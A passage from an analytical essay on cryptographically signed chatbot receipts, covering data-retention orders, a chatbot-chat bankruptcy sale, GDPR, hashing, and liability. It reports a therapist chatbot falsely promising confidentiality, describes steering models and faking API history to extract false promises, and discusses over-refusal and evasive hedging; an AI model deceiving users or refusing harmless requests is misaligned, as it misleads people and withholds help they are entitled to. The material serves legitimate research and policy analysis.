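Green's remedy also conflicts with the public logs that stop companies from backdating receipts. If a log shows that a receipt existed in 2026, publishing the signing key in 2029 would not make that receipt deniable. Green considered a similar objection for email and dismissed it as "basically irrelevant", since most stolen mail has sat in a mailbox without an independent time-stamp. But a provider that logged every receipt would time-stamp them all, so it has to choose whether receipts expire. A customer with a slow-moving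 injury claim may want them to last, while someone who fears blackmail may want them to expire.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI showed how quickly a lawsuit can override a promise to delete data. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*, Wang, 2025). The order covered even data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. The next day, OpenAI (2025) wrote to her that the order forced it to disregard commitments to hundreds of millions of people.

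OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order to retain data covered ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans, its Team plan, and most businesses that use the models through an API. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans and API customers whose contracts bar OpenAI from storing their data, so it gave the least protection to the people with the least bargaining power.

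Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned some users would probably want to delete their chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is a fair guess about a few people, but acting on it meant keeping everyone's deleted chats. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. In October the company said it was still storing some user data from April to September, because the Times continued to demand it.

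### Twenty million conversations

The next dispute was over handing chats to the plaintiffs, which is more intrusive than keeping them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the news organizations asked for a sample of 120 million conversations in July 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed, and the news organizations accepted. In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search that sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

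Wang ordered the full sample on November 7. She reasoned that even conversations that copied nothing could matter, because OpenAI was arguing that its use of the articles was fair. OpenAI protested in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it would have to expose people unconnected to the lawsuit, chosen at random from two years of consumer chats. According to Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, a Times spokesperson replied that "No ChatGPT user’s privacy is at risk", since OpenAI would anonymize the chats itself and a court order would restrict their use.

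Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026. He relied on the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and the restrictions on use. OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily. He also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence.

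The Times's assurance was too strong. Software can remove names and passwords, but a long chat about someone's unusual job, small town and rare illness may still identify them. However, OpenAI's alternative would have let a defendant decide which evidence its opponents saw. In July 2026 the news organizations asked a judge to sanction the company. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding, for two years, tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), adds their claim that OpenAI had already built a database of about 78 million anonymized chats for its own use. If those allegations are true, OpenAI's concern for its users' privacy was at least partly a litigation tactic.

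In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the preservation order by suggesting an "AI privilege". He said talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, who can give it up. If an AI privilege worked the same way, the refund customer could still use her own chats as evidence, and nobody else could demand them.

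But the privilege would also cover chats that other people need as evidence. It would have made it harder for the estate of Suzanne Adams to get her son's full ChatGPT history, and for Robby Starbuck to find people who had received Google's false answers. Lawyers and doctors also owe duties of loyalty to their clients and patients and can lose their licenses for breaking them, but Altman proposed the confidentiality without those duties. It would be easier to justify a narrower privilege that protected users from prosecutors and hostile spouses but did not apply when the AI company was the defendant.

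A company can avoid much of this by keeping less data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that a company really concerned about privacy would not collect all this data in the first place (*OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*).

### Chats in a bankruptcy sale

A company that promised to protect users' conversations may also try to sell them if it goes bankrupt. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The data for sale also included users' profiles and IP addresses, and risk scores for users the company had flagged, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. In some of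 the chats, users talked to "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicide.

Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. One of its chatbots, a character that posed as a therapist, went further and told consumer groups testing it that anything they shared "stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). A signed receipt would prove that the model had made that promise, but it would also add another sensitive record that someone could buy.

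The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected that users could not delete their data before the transfer and that the buyer could ignore the old privacy policy and resell the chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) quotes North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data.

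Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that had existed for three days, was the first buyer to sign. Rijo (2026) analyzed its $10 million contract of November 16 in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI's assurances about privacy and consent would lapse when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order freeing the buyer from liability for "any user interactions" before that date. The buyer would therefore own the record of what the chatbots had told people without being liable for it.

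Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says that chats are moving with the platform so that users can keep their accounts and histories, that the data of under-18s will not move, and that the buyer is committed to existing privacy standards. Many users probably want to keep months of conversation. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and whether the commitment is enforceable depends on what the court writes into its order. The announcement does not say what will happen to minors' chats, which could be important evidence for families who have not yet sued.

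### Erasure rights in Europe

Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the European Union can ask a company to erase their personal data. The company may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, or if the law of the EU or a member state requires it to keep them. An American court order is not one of these exceptions, so a US court can forbid a company to delete data that a European regulator orders it to erase. In an October 2025 update, OpenAI said it no longer had to retain conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

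Keeping every European conversation indefinitely in case somebody sues would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's rule that companies keep personal data no longer than they need it. A provider could more easily defend keeping logs for a fixed period based on how long customers have to bring a claim.

Hashes raise a harder problem, because nobody can remove one from an append-only log. A company that erases the text of a chat but leaves its hash may not have complied with the GDPR, which still treats data as personal if someone can reasonably link them to an individual, even after the company has replaced the name with a code. The EU's highest court held in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one holder but not for another. Keeping a hash is therefore risky if an outsider can match it to a likely question and an account. In 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data protection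 regulator suggested adding a secret random value before hashing and later destroying both the text and the secret. The regulator considered the result close to erasure.

### How to guess a hashed question

The random value matters because a plain hash hides a short question very badly. Suppose an employer obtains a receipt from a worker's laptop. The receipt contains the hash of the worker's question but not its words. The employer writes a list of ten million likely questions, such as "How do I join a union?" and "Can I be fired while pregnant?", hashes each one and looks for a match. At ten million hashes a second, this takes

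`10,000,000 questions ÷ 10,000,000 hashes per second = 1 second`

Now suppose the worker's software had added a secret random value of 128 bits to the question before hashing it. There are 2^128 such values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Even if the employer guesses the question correctly, trying every value with it would take

`2^128 ÷ 10,000,000 per second ≈ 3.4 × 10^31 seconds ≈ 10^24 years`

This works only while the value stays secret. In *AEX*, the provider sends the customer's random value back with its response. Someone who steals the receipt along with the value can test guesses as quickly as before, although a list of hashes prepared in advance would be useless. The formula for a complete reply has no random value, and Guan warns that short outputs may be guessable too. A stock refusal to discuss suicide would be easy to test for. A safer design would use separate random values for the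 question and the answer, and keep both out of the receipt.

Random values do not hide the rest of the receipt. The time, the model's name and the number of messages may be enough to show that someone was talking to a therapy chatbot at three in the morning.

They also let someone make a receipt worthless. If only the user has the random value and loses it, nobody can check the receipt against the conversation. If the company keeps a copy, a court can order the company to hand it over, and the user's privacy again depends on the company. If a company erases chats on request, an auditor comparing the public log with the stored conversations cannot tell a user's deletion from a cover-up. The company could keep a deletion request signed by the user's device, but that would leave a permanent record that the user wanted something deleted. Stein's reasoning about why people delete chats shows how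 a court might interpret that record.

### Receipts that only the user keeps

A provider could sign each response, send the receipt to the user and store nothing. No court could then order it to produce millions of chats, and no buyer could acquire them in a bankruptcy. The refund customer would lose little, as long as she saved the receipt.

This arrangement moves the risk to the user's devices. Someone who breaks into her account would find signed copies of everything, which is the danger Green identified in old email. A court could also order her to produce them. And the provider would have no records it could use to refute a fake or to find out how many other people its model had misinformed.

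In November 2025, OpenAI announced plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that nobody else could read them, not "even OpenAI". Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and a small team would review the worst cases. If OpenAI could not read its stored chats, it could not search them for a false accusation against a stranger. Most users may find the added privacy worth that loss, but the stranger has no say in the decision.

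### Showing only part of a conversation

The customer may have asked the shop's chatbot about her coat during a conversation about gifts for someone she is seeing secretly. A Merkle tree, the structure public logs use for receipts, could let her prove the refund promise without revealing the rest. The provider would build the tree from the messages, hashing each with its own random value, and sign the root.

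Suppose the conversation has eight messages, and the last two are her question about the coat and the chatbot's reply. She gives the court those two messages with their random values, the combined hash of messages 5 and 6, and the combined hash of messages 1 to 4. The court can use these to recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. It learns nothing about the other six messages except that they exist.

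The shop loses some protection, because the hidden messages might include her request for a story about a generous shop. A court could order her to show them only to the judge. The shop could also produce its own copy if it had kept one, but it would then be storing the conversation she was trying to protect.

### Signatures that only one person can check

Another option is a designated-verifier signature, which convinces only a verifier chosen in advance. If that verifier is the customer, the result resembles off-the-record messaging. She can be sure that the shop sent the reply but cannot prove it to a court, so the signature does not help her hold the shop to its promise.

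The shop could instead designate an arbitration service. In the simplest version, the shop and the arbitrator share a secret key, and the shop uses it to compute a code for each conversation, as Alice does for Bob. The arbitrator could check the code and order a refund. But a thief who stole the conversation could not prove to a newspaper or a blackmail victim's family that it was real, because neither could check the code.

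The customer would have to trust the arbitrator heavily. She cannot check the code herself, so a dishonest shop could send her an invalid one unless the arbitrator tested it at once. The test needn't expose her question, because the code can cover a hash made with a secret random value. An appeal court or a reporter would have to take the arbitrator's word for the result. This could work well for refunds, but less well for an accusation against a powerful company, where the public may have good reason to check the evidence itself.

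### People who hold no receipt

All these methods protect the person in the conversation, but they do least for the people it is about. A stranger whom a chatbot accuses of a crime has no receipt, no random value and no arbitrator to ask. Mark Walters learned of ChatGPT's accusation from a friend. If the provider had kept no record, a user who didn't want to tell him could have erased the only evidence by closing the window.

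Providers could avoid some of this conflict by counting false statements without keeping the conversations that contained them. OpenAI may already have had such a tool for copyright. According to Сизов, the news organizations allege that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI introduced a Bloom filter, a compact table that can test whether a piece of text is probably on a list, and used it on ChatGPT's outputs. A provider could similarly respond to a complaint like Starbuck's by checking each new answer for his name alongside the accusation and storing only the date and a running total.

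An accusation is harder to detect than a copied sentence because a model can word it in many ways, so the provider would need another model to read the answers. It would also need safeguards against politicians who wanted to monitor what chatbots told people about them. The provider could start counting the false answers only after the complaint. The count would show that they continued after the provider knew of them, which is useful evidence of fault, but a claimant who needed a witness would still have to find one.

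## How genuine records can mislead

An unaltered receipt can still give a false picture of how a chatbot behaves. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes this point about signed photographs, whose signatures cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. With a chatbot, the unrecorded events are usually what the user did to get the answer, or what the company did to the answer before signing it.

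### Steering and cropping

The refund customer could ask the shop's chatbot, "Which of your refund rules covers my coat?" The question assumes that one does, and a model that tends to agree with users may answer as if that were true. She could also ask it to play a character, or press for the answer she wants over several messages. Google accuses Robby Starbuck of something similar.

People who reach a model through an API can also invent the earlier part of a conversation, because their software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. If the invented history has the chatbot explaining that sale goods qualify for refunds, the model will probably build on that. If it then replies "Yes, you can have a full refund", that reply is real output, and a signature on it is valid.

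Cropping a record takes no technical skill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a genuine recording of a senior minister's speech circulated during India's 2024 election after someone had cut it to reverse its meaning. According to the book, this clip had more political effect than the campaign's synthetic ones. A customer who reveals only the last two messages of a signed conversation could mislead a court in the same way.

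### One answer in a thousand

Suppose the chatbot answers a plain question about the coat correctly 999 times in 1,000, and promises a refund the other time. Someone who wants that promise can keep asking in new conversations until it appears. If each try has probability p of producing it, the probability of getting it at least once in n tries is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

For 3,000 tries, that gives:

`1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95`

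So a persistent customer has about a 95% chance of getting at least one signed promise, and would get three on average. She can throw away the other receipts, and the one she keeps will look exactly like a receipt from someone who asked once.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much repetition can matter. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random in the usual way and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

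A company could fairly object to anyone presenting such an answer as typical. But rarity is a poor excuse if the company has many users. If 3,000 honest customers each ask the shop's chatbot once, there is the same 95% chance that at least one gets the false promise. Companies can also anticipate rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests on a limited number of queries to predict failures across up to 1,000 times as many. The honest customer and the persistent one would both have genuine receipts, so a court would need to know how many times each had asked and whether she believed the answer to tell them apart.

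### Signing the whole history

A record of every attempt would help. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep one in chat services that let users edit old questions and regenerate answers. Whenever a user does either, the software keeps the earlier version as a separate branch. Each branch is a chain of hashes that also covers the model's settings and the time. Merkle trees combine the branches and conversations into one root hash for the whole account, which both the user and the company sign. Three thousand regenerated answers would leave 3,000 branches, and deleting a conversation would leave a marker in its place. In a test with 21 KB of text, the security data added only 0.9% to storage.

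The design also guards against invented history, because the record includes only answers that the company's server generated. API customers sometimes have good reasons to supply earlier turns, such as moving a conversation from another company's model. The provider could check each of these turns for its own signature and mark any without one as the customer's text. A judge would then see that the chatbot had never explained the supposed refund rule.

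Users of Xing and colleagues' system can still share an excerpt. The recipient can confirm that nobody has altered it, but not that it fairly represents the conversation. A determined user could also spread 3,000 attempts over many accounts. The shop might spot thousands of identical questions in its own logs, if it keeps them, but storing everyone's chats brings back the privacy risks. In an ordinary refund dispute, it would be simpler to order the customer to produce the whole conversation and ask her under oath how often she had tried.

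### Asking again

An expert can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often the disputed answer appears. The expert needs the exact context, the model's version and its settings, especially the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

Even with all of these, the expert may not get the original answer back. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial models can answer the same request differently even at a temperature of zero, when they should always pick the most likely token. The main cause is that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size slightly changes how the numbers round. According to msuiche, the company's researchers sent one request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first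 102 tokens. They also released code to address the problem, as Willison (2025) notes.

Estimating how typical an answer is doesn't require an exact repeat. If 3,000 new runs never produce the refund promise, the formula above lets the expert say with 95% confidence that the chatbot makes it less than once in 1,000 tries. Angell and colleagues found a cheaper method. They modify the model so that it gives the unwanted answer more often, then correct for the change:

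`estimate = average of [h × (original probability ÷ modified probability)]`

Here h is 1 if a sampled answer is the unwanted kind and 0 otherwise. If the modified model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer counts as one hundredth. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so for a closed model the developer would have to run the test or give an expert that access.

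The expert must also use the customer's exact words. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The shop could therefore mislead with a single true figure, by reporting that one wording almost never produces the promise when many customers use another that often does.

Re-running fails once the developer has changed or withdrawn the model. Three thousand runs on its successor would show only how the successor behaves, and if the developer had fixed the fault after a complaint, they would make the original answer look like a rare accident. New system prompts, filters or search results can have the same effect. New hardware matters too, though probably less. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors can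 alter answers, especially in models that reason at length, because an early rounding difference can change the reasoning that follows.

A developer could solve most of this by keeping retired models and their old system prompts for as long as customers can sue. It could also run the test as soon as someone complains and sign the result. Outsiders cannot do either with a closed model, so the developer's choices determine whether anyone can later show that an answer was common.

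### What a company can leave out

In an essay calling on AI companies to sign their outputs, meawoppl (2026) predicts that they will settle for "selective signing". They might sign only for certain models or paying customers, let signatures expire, or leave part of the input out of the signature. meawoppl expects them to do this for commercial reasons, since customers could share a signed legal analysis instead of each paying for their own. Selective signing would also suit a company that feared embarrassment. It could sign the answers of a cautious office assistant but not those of a companion chatbot for teenagers, although the chatbot's answers are far more likely to end up in court.

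*AEX* offers a partial remedy by letting the user's software mark a signature as required. A service that cannot provide one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. This prevents a company from dropping signatures without the user noticing, though the company can still decline to sign.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes signing the commands that a model sends to other software but not its prose, so that harmless reformatting in transit does not break the signature. This is a good way to protect an agent from tampering, but a signature that covers the command to pay a refund would not cover a sentence promising one.

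A company can also change an answer before signing it. The refund customer is unaffected, because she relied on the words she saw. But a researcher who collects signed answers to study the model would be misled if a filter had replaced the worst ones. Records that leave out the system prompt can also mislead people about what caused an answer. After Grok's system prompt was changed in May 2025, a signed record of only the question and answer would have made it look as if the model had raised "white genocide" without being instructed to. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes the same weakness in signed media, where a valid signature can cover misleading statements.

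### Training models to avoid embarrassment

A developer that could not disown its models' answers might train them to hedge or refuse, to avoid signing anything embarrassing. Nobody can yet measure this effect directly, because no major developer signs all its models' answers. The best available evidence is how companies have responded to other legal and reputational risks.

In late 2024, users discovered that certain names made ChatGPT fail. 404 Media found that typing "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain" or "Jonathan Turley" anywhere in a prompt produced an error and ended the chat. Other blocked names included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case, and he threatened to sue in 2023. TechSpot reported that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false claim. Turley, a law professor, had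 written that ChatGPT defamed him.

A report in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stopped the output before it reached the user. Willison (2024) notes that the API was unaffected, so OpenAI had changed the ChatGPT apps and not the underlying model. This is fairly strong evidence that the threat of a lawsuit can change what users see, at least for Hood, but it is weaker for the other names. It was never clear which David Mayer the filter was meant for. The filter protected Hood from a repeat of the lie, but it also prevented users from asking anything else about him or about other people with his name. Google introduced a broader restriction in 2024, when it made its Gemini chatbot decline questions about elections and described this as caution.

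Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures it with 962 prompts from one test and 214 from another, all of which sound sensitive but are safe to answer. A second model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of replies labelled as either kind of refusal.

Current models seem to do well on the older tests of this kind. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts each, 5,914 of them from over-refusal tests, and found that the classic tests leave little room for improvement. Specialized questions are harder to judge. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 141 biology research prompts to 19 models, five times each, and argues that the raw refusal rate ranks leading models wrongly. It adds 15 requests that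 a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time, because otherwise a model that answered everything would look best.

These tests would probably show a sharp rise in refusals if developers began signing. They are less suited to detecting answers that technically respond but contain so many caveats that the reader learns nothing. To find out whether signing makes models evasive, researchers would need to have people compare how useful the answers were before and after a developer began signing.

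### Real answers dismissed as fake

Calling a genuine record a forgery can also mislead people. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called the benefit of doing this the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. An AI company could do the same with a real screenshot, and the claim would be believable because companies do face fake ones. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns international criminal trials, notes that such a claim can be useful even if it never persuades the judges. The other side may still have to spend time and money answering it.

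Five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults tested whether politicians gain support by calling real scandals fake. Participants read about or watched a politician's real offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story fake, while others typically saw no response. When the scandal was in writing, calling it fake raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. When the scandal was on video, only one of four comparisons found a gain. Participants did not consistently stop believing the scandal, so some apparently became more supportive without believing the denial. A fact-check could eliminate the gain in support.

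Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a clearer result with video. Each of 182 participants in Germany watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologized. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians averaged 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, but 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

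Every group read a statement, so the apology may have hurt the politicians more than the lie helped them. Belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the difference in ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). The American results on written scandals are probably the better guide for disputes about chatbots, because a transcript is also text and easy to fake. If so, a signature that anyone can check might work like the fact-check.

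### What happens to answers without a signature

Signing would largely remove the liar's dividend for answers that carry a signature, but it could increase it for the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this for political recordings. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 recordings are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. Without signatures, 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass the detector, so a recording that passes is genuine with a probability of 96%. If 90% of the genuine recordings carry signatures, only 66.5 unsigned genuine ones pass, and the probability that an unsigned recording is genuine falls:

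`66.5 ÷ (66.5 + 30) ≈ 69%`

Screenshots of text are harder to authenticate because they contain little for a detector to examine. Without a detector, the same assumptions give 70% before signing and 70 ÷ (70 + 300), or about 19%, afterward.

The book considers this drop a strength of signing, since it gives people a reason to sign whatever they want others to believe. That makes sense for a campaign filming its own candidate, but much less for a chatbot, where the user needs the proof but the company decides whether to sign, and may later want to deny the answer.

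The model also assumes that people draw sensible conclusions from a missing signature. Experiments with images suggest that people notice such gaps but don't always interpret them sensibly. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), 595 people in the United States and Britain rated posts in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated them again with information about where the media came from. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, people trusted media less when this information was incomplete, sometimes wrongly. A record can be incomplete just because someone used editing software that didn't support the standard.

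Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found a similar spillover in the opposite direction in *Implied Authenticity Effect*. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them containing AI images, and labeled three of the AI images for some participants. The labels lowered belief in those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabeled ones by about a fifth as much. If people take a missing warning label as a sign that an image is genuine, they could plausibly take a missing signature as a sign that a chatbot's answer is not.

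Complete records can build trust. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested labels on news images with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*. They found that the labels led people to find the images more credible and trust the news outlets more. But in an experiment with 2,870 British adults, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found that many mistook a real news photo for an AI image, and that labels did little to correct such mistakes.

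A company that signed only some of its answers would make the others easier to disown. Signing every answer would avoid most of this problem, but people would still share screenshots, which lose the signature. Chat apps could show a short code beside each answer so that people could trace a screenshot to the signed receipt, if the user chose to share the receipt and someone had kept a copy.

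## Whether the law should require signed records

Large AI companies could sign every answer with methods that websites have used for decades, yet none is known to offer its customers signed records that outsiders can check. A law could require these records, and the case for it depends partly on why companies don't already offer them, because some reasons, such as weak demand, may never go away on their own.

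### Why large developers don't sign

Some advocates of signing think commercial reasons keep developers from signing their models' outputs. A customer who could prove that a model's analysis of a standard contract was genuine could resell it to a hundred others, while the developer earned only one fee.

The worry that resold answers would mean lost queries explains withholding receipts for expensive work better than for cheap work. Hardly anyone would buy a used answer if a fresh one cost three cents. People are more likely to resell a research job that costs hundreds of dollars. But ChatGPT's subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so OpenAI saves the cost of generating another answer when they reuse one. If lost queries were the main worry, OpenAI would have little reason to withhold receipts from subscribers.

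Engineering effort is a weaker explanation. Signing takes milliseconds, and Anthropic and Google already sign their models' reasoning for their own purposes. Developers have also started watermarking text, which is harder. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic began in August, as European marking rules took effect. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI announced in October it would watermark ChatGPT's text in the EU and let API customers opt in. Receipts would still need an agreed format and a permanent archive of old keys, which may explain a delay but not years of inaction.

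Privacy is a good reason for a company not to store more conversations, but it doesn't explain why the company would refuse to give a signed receipt to a user who asks for one and keeps the only copy.

Legal exposure is a more convincing reason not to issue receipts. A developer that holds the only reliable log can use it when it helps, as OpenAI did against Mark Walters, and resist handing it over when it doesn't. Receipts would give the same evidence to people who might otherwise never sue. The added risk may be modest, because developers rarely deny that their models wrote something, but a cautious lawyer would see little benefit in taking it. No developer has publicly given this reason.

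Weak demand probably matters at least as much. Most people never need to prove what a chatbot told them, and the refund customer finds out that she needs proof only when the shop refuses to pay. Businesses that want receipts can already get them from small providers such as Phala. If OpenAI or Anthropic turned down a large customer that offered to pay for receipts, that would be good evidence for one of the other explanations.

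If the main obstacle is that too few customers want signed records, competition is unlikely to make developers provide them. Some of the people who would benefit most, such as those whom a chatbot defames in someone else's conversation, aren't the developer's customers. That is a better argument for a law than the suspicion that companies are protecting their revenue.

### Who should answer for the output

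In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that a company should be responsible for what its AI agents say, just as it is for what its human staff say. A business that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their errors, and a doctor who gave dangerously wrong advice would be liable for malpractice. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software.

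Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google's AI Overviews produce 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces an overview, so the real number must be lower, but even a tenth of the estimate would be about 138 million errors a day. They accept that liability might make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, and write, "We're OK with this outcome."

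In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) says American courts should follow the Munich ruling because Google presents its AI summaries in its own voice. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) say Congress should make companies that build or deploy an AI system liable for its output "unless a human adopts the output as their own". They accuse AI companies of calling output free speech when governments regulate it and disowning it when someone sues. In spring 2026, for example, xAI told a federal court in Colorado that Grok's outputs were protected speech, although it had blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on a code update.

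A charge of hypocrisy is not an adequate answer to the free speech defense. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, warns that if the US Constitution did not protect AI output, the government could dictate what models tell people about Gaza or slavery. He bases the protection mainly on the user's right to receive ideas. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people confirm to the post office that they wanted foreign political propaganda, and he sees restrictions on chatbots as a similar insult to adults. He adds that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and build filters.

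The free speech argument is strong against laws that ban answers on political subjects, but much weaker against liability for a false accusation or a broken promise. Newspapers have full free speech rights and still pay for libel, and a shop can't escape a contract by calling its offer speech. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at a September panel run by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). She said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, but that it would be wrong to treat everything or nothing as speech.

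A duty to sign would interfere less with speech than a ban, because the company would only have to confirm where the text came from. The duty could still face a constitutional challenge as forced speech, particularly if regulators also decided which answers needed warnings.

Whether liability would hold back innovation depends on how strict it is. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for certain harms however careful it was, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains. A start-up might not survive a claim that Google could easily pay, so strict liability could protect the biggest companies from competition. It could also end imperfect services that help people who can't afford the professionals Schneier and Sanders compare chatbots to.

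In reply, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) says that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to find and fix risks before release. MacCarthy's *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (2025) proposes a narrower rule, under which a company is liable for a chatbot's advice if a human would be liable for giving it. A court would then have to decide which human to compare the chatbot to, since a doctor who names the wrong dose may owe damages but a friend who does the same over dinner usually won't.

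Users contribute to output too. The objection is strongest when a user spends an hour steering a model toward a false answer and then sues over it. Stanger and Schneier's exception would cover someone who asks for a fake news story and publishes it, but not this user, who hasn't adopted the answer as their own. A signed history of the conversation could show the steering, but not what the user did with the answer afterward.

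None of these liability proposals requires signatures. The Munich court ruled against Google on the basis of emails and a printout. A legislature could also make companies sign everything while leaving their disclaimers and $100 caps in force. The refund customer could then prove what she was promised but might not be able to enforce it. Chaturvedi and colleagues call transparency without accountability "publication without consequence", and liability without accountability "punishment without proof".

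### What the law already requires

Of existing laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring signed records. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the appliedAI Institute. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A shop's returns chatbot would not normally count as high-risk.

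These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It explains that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could run for years without keeping the logs required of newer systems.

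Even then, the logs don't have to contain the model's words. Article 12 requires the logs to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the time of each use and the input that led to a match. The article does not require the logs to be signed.

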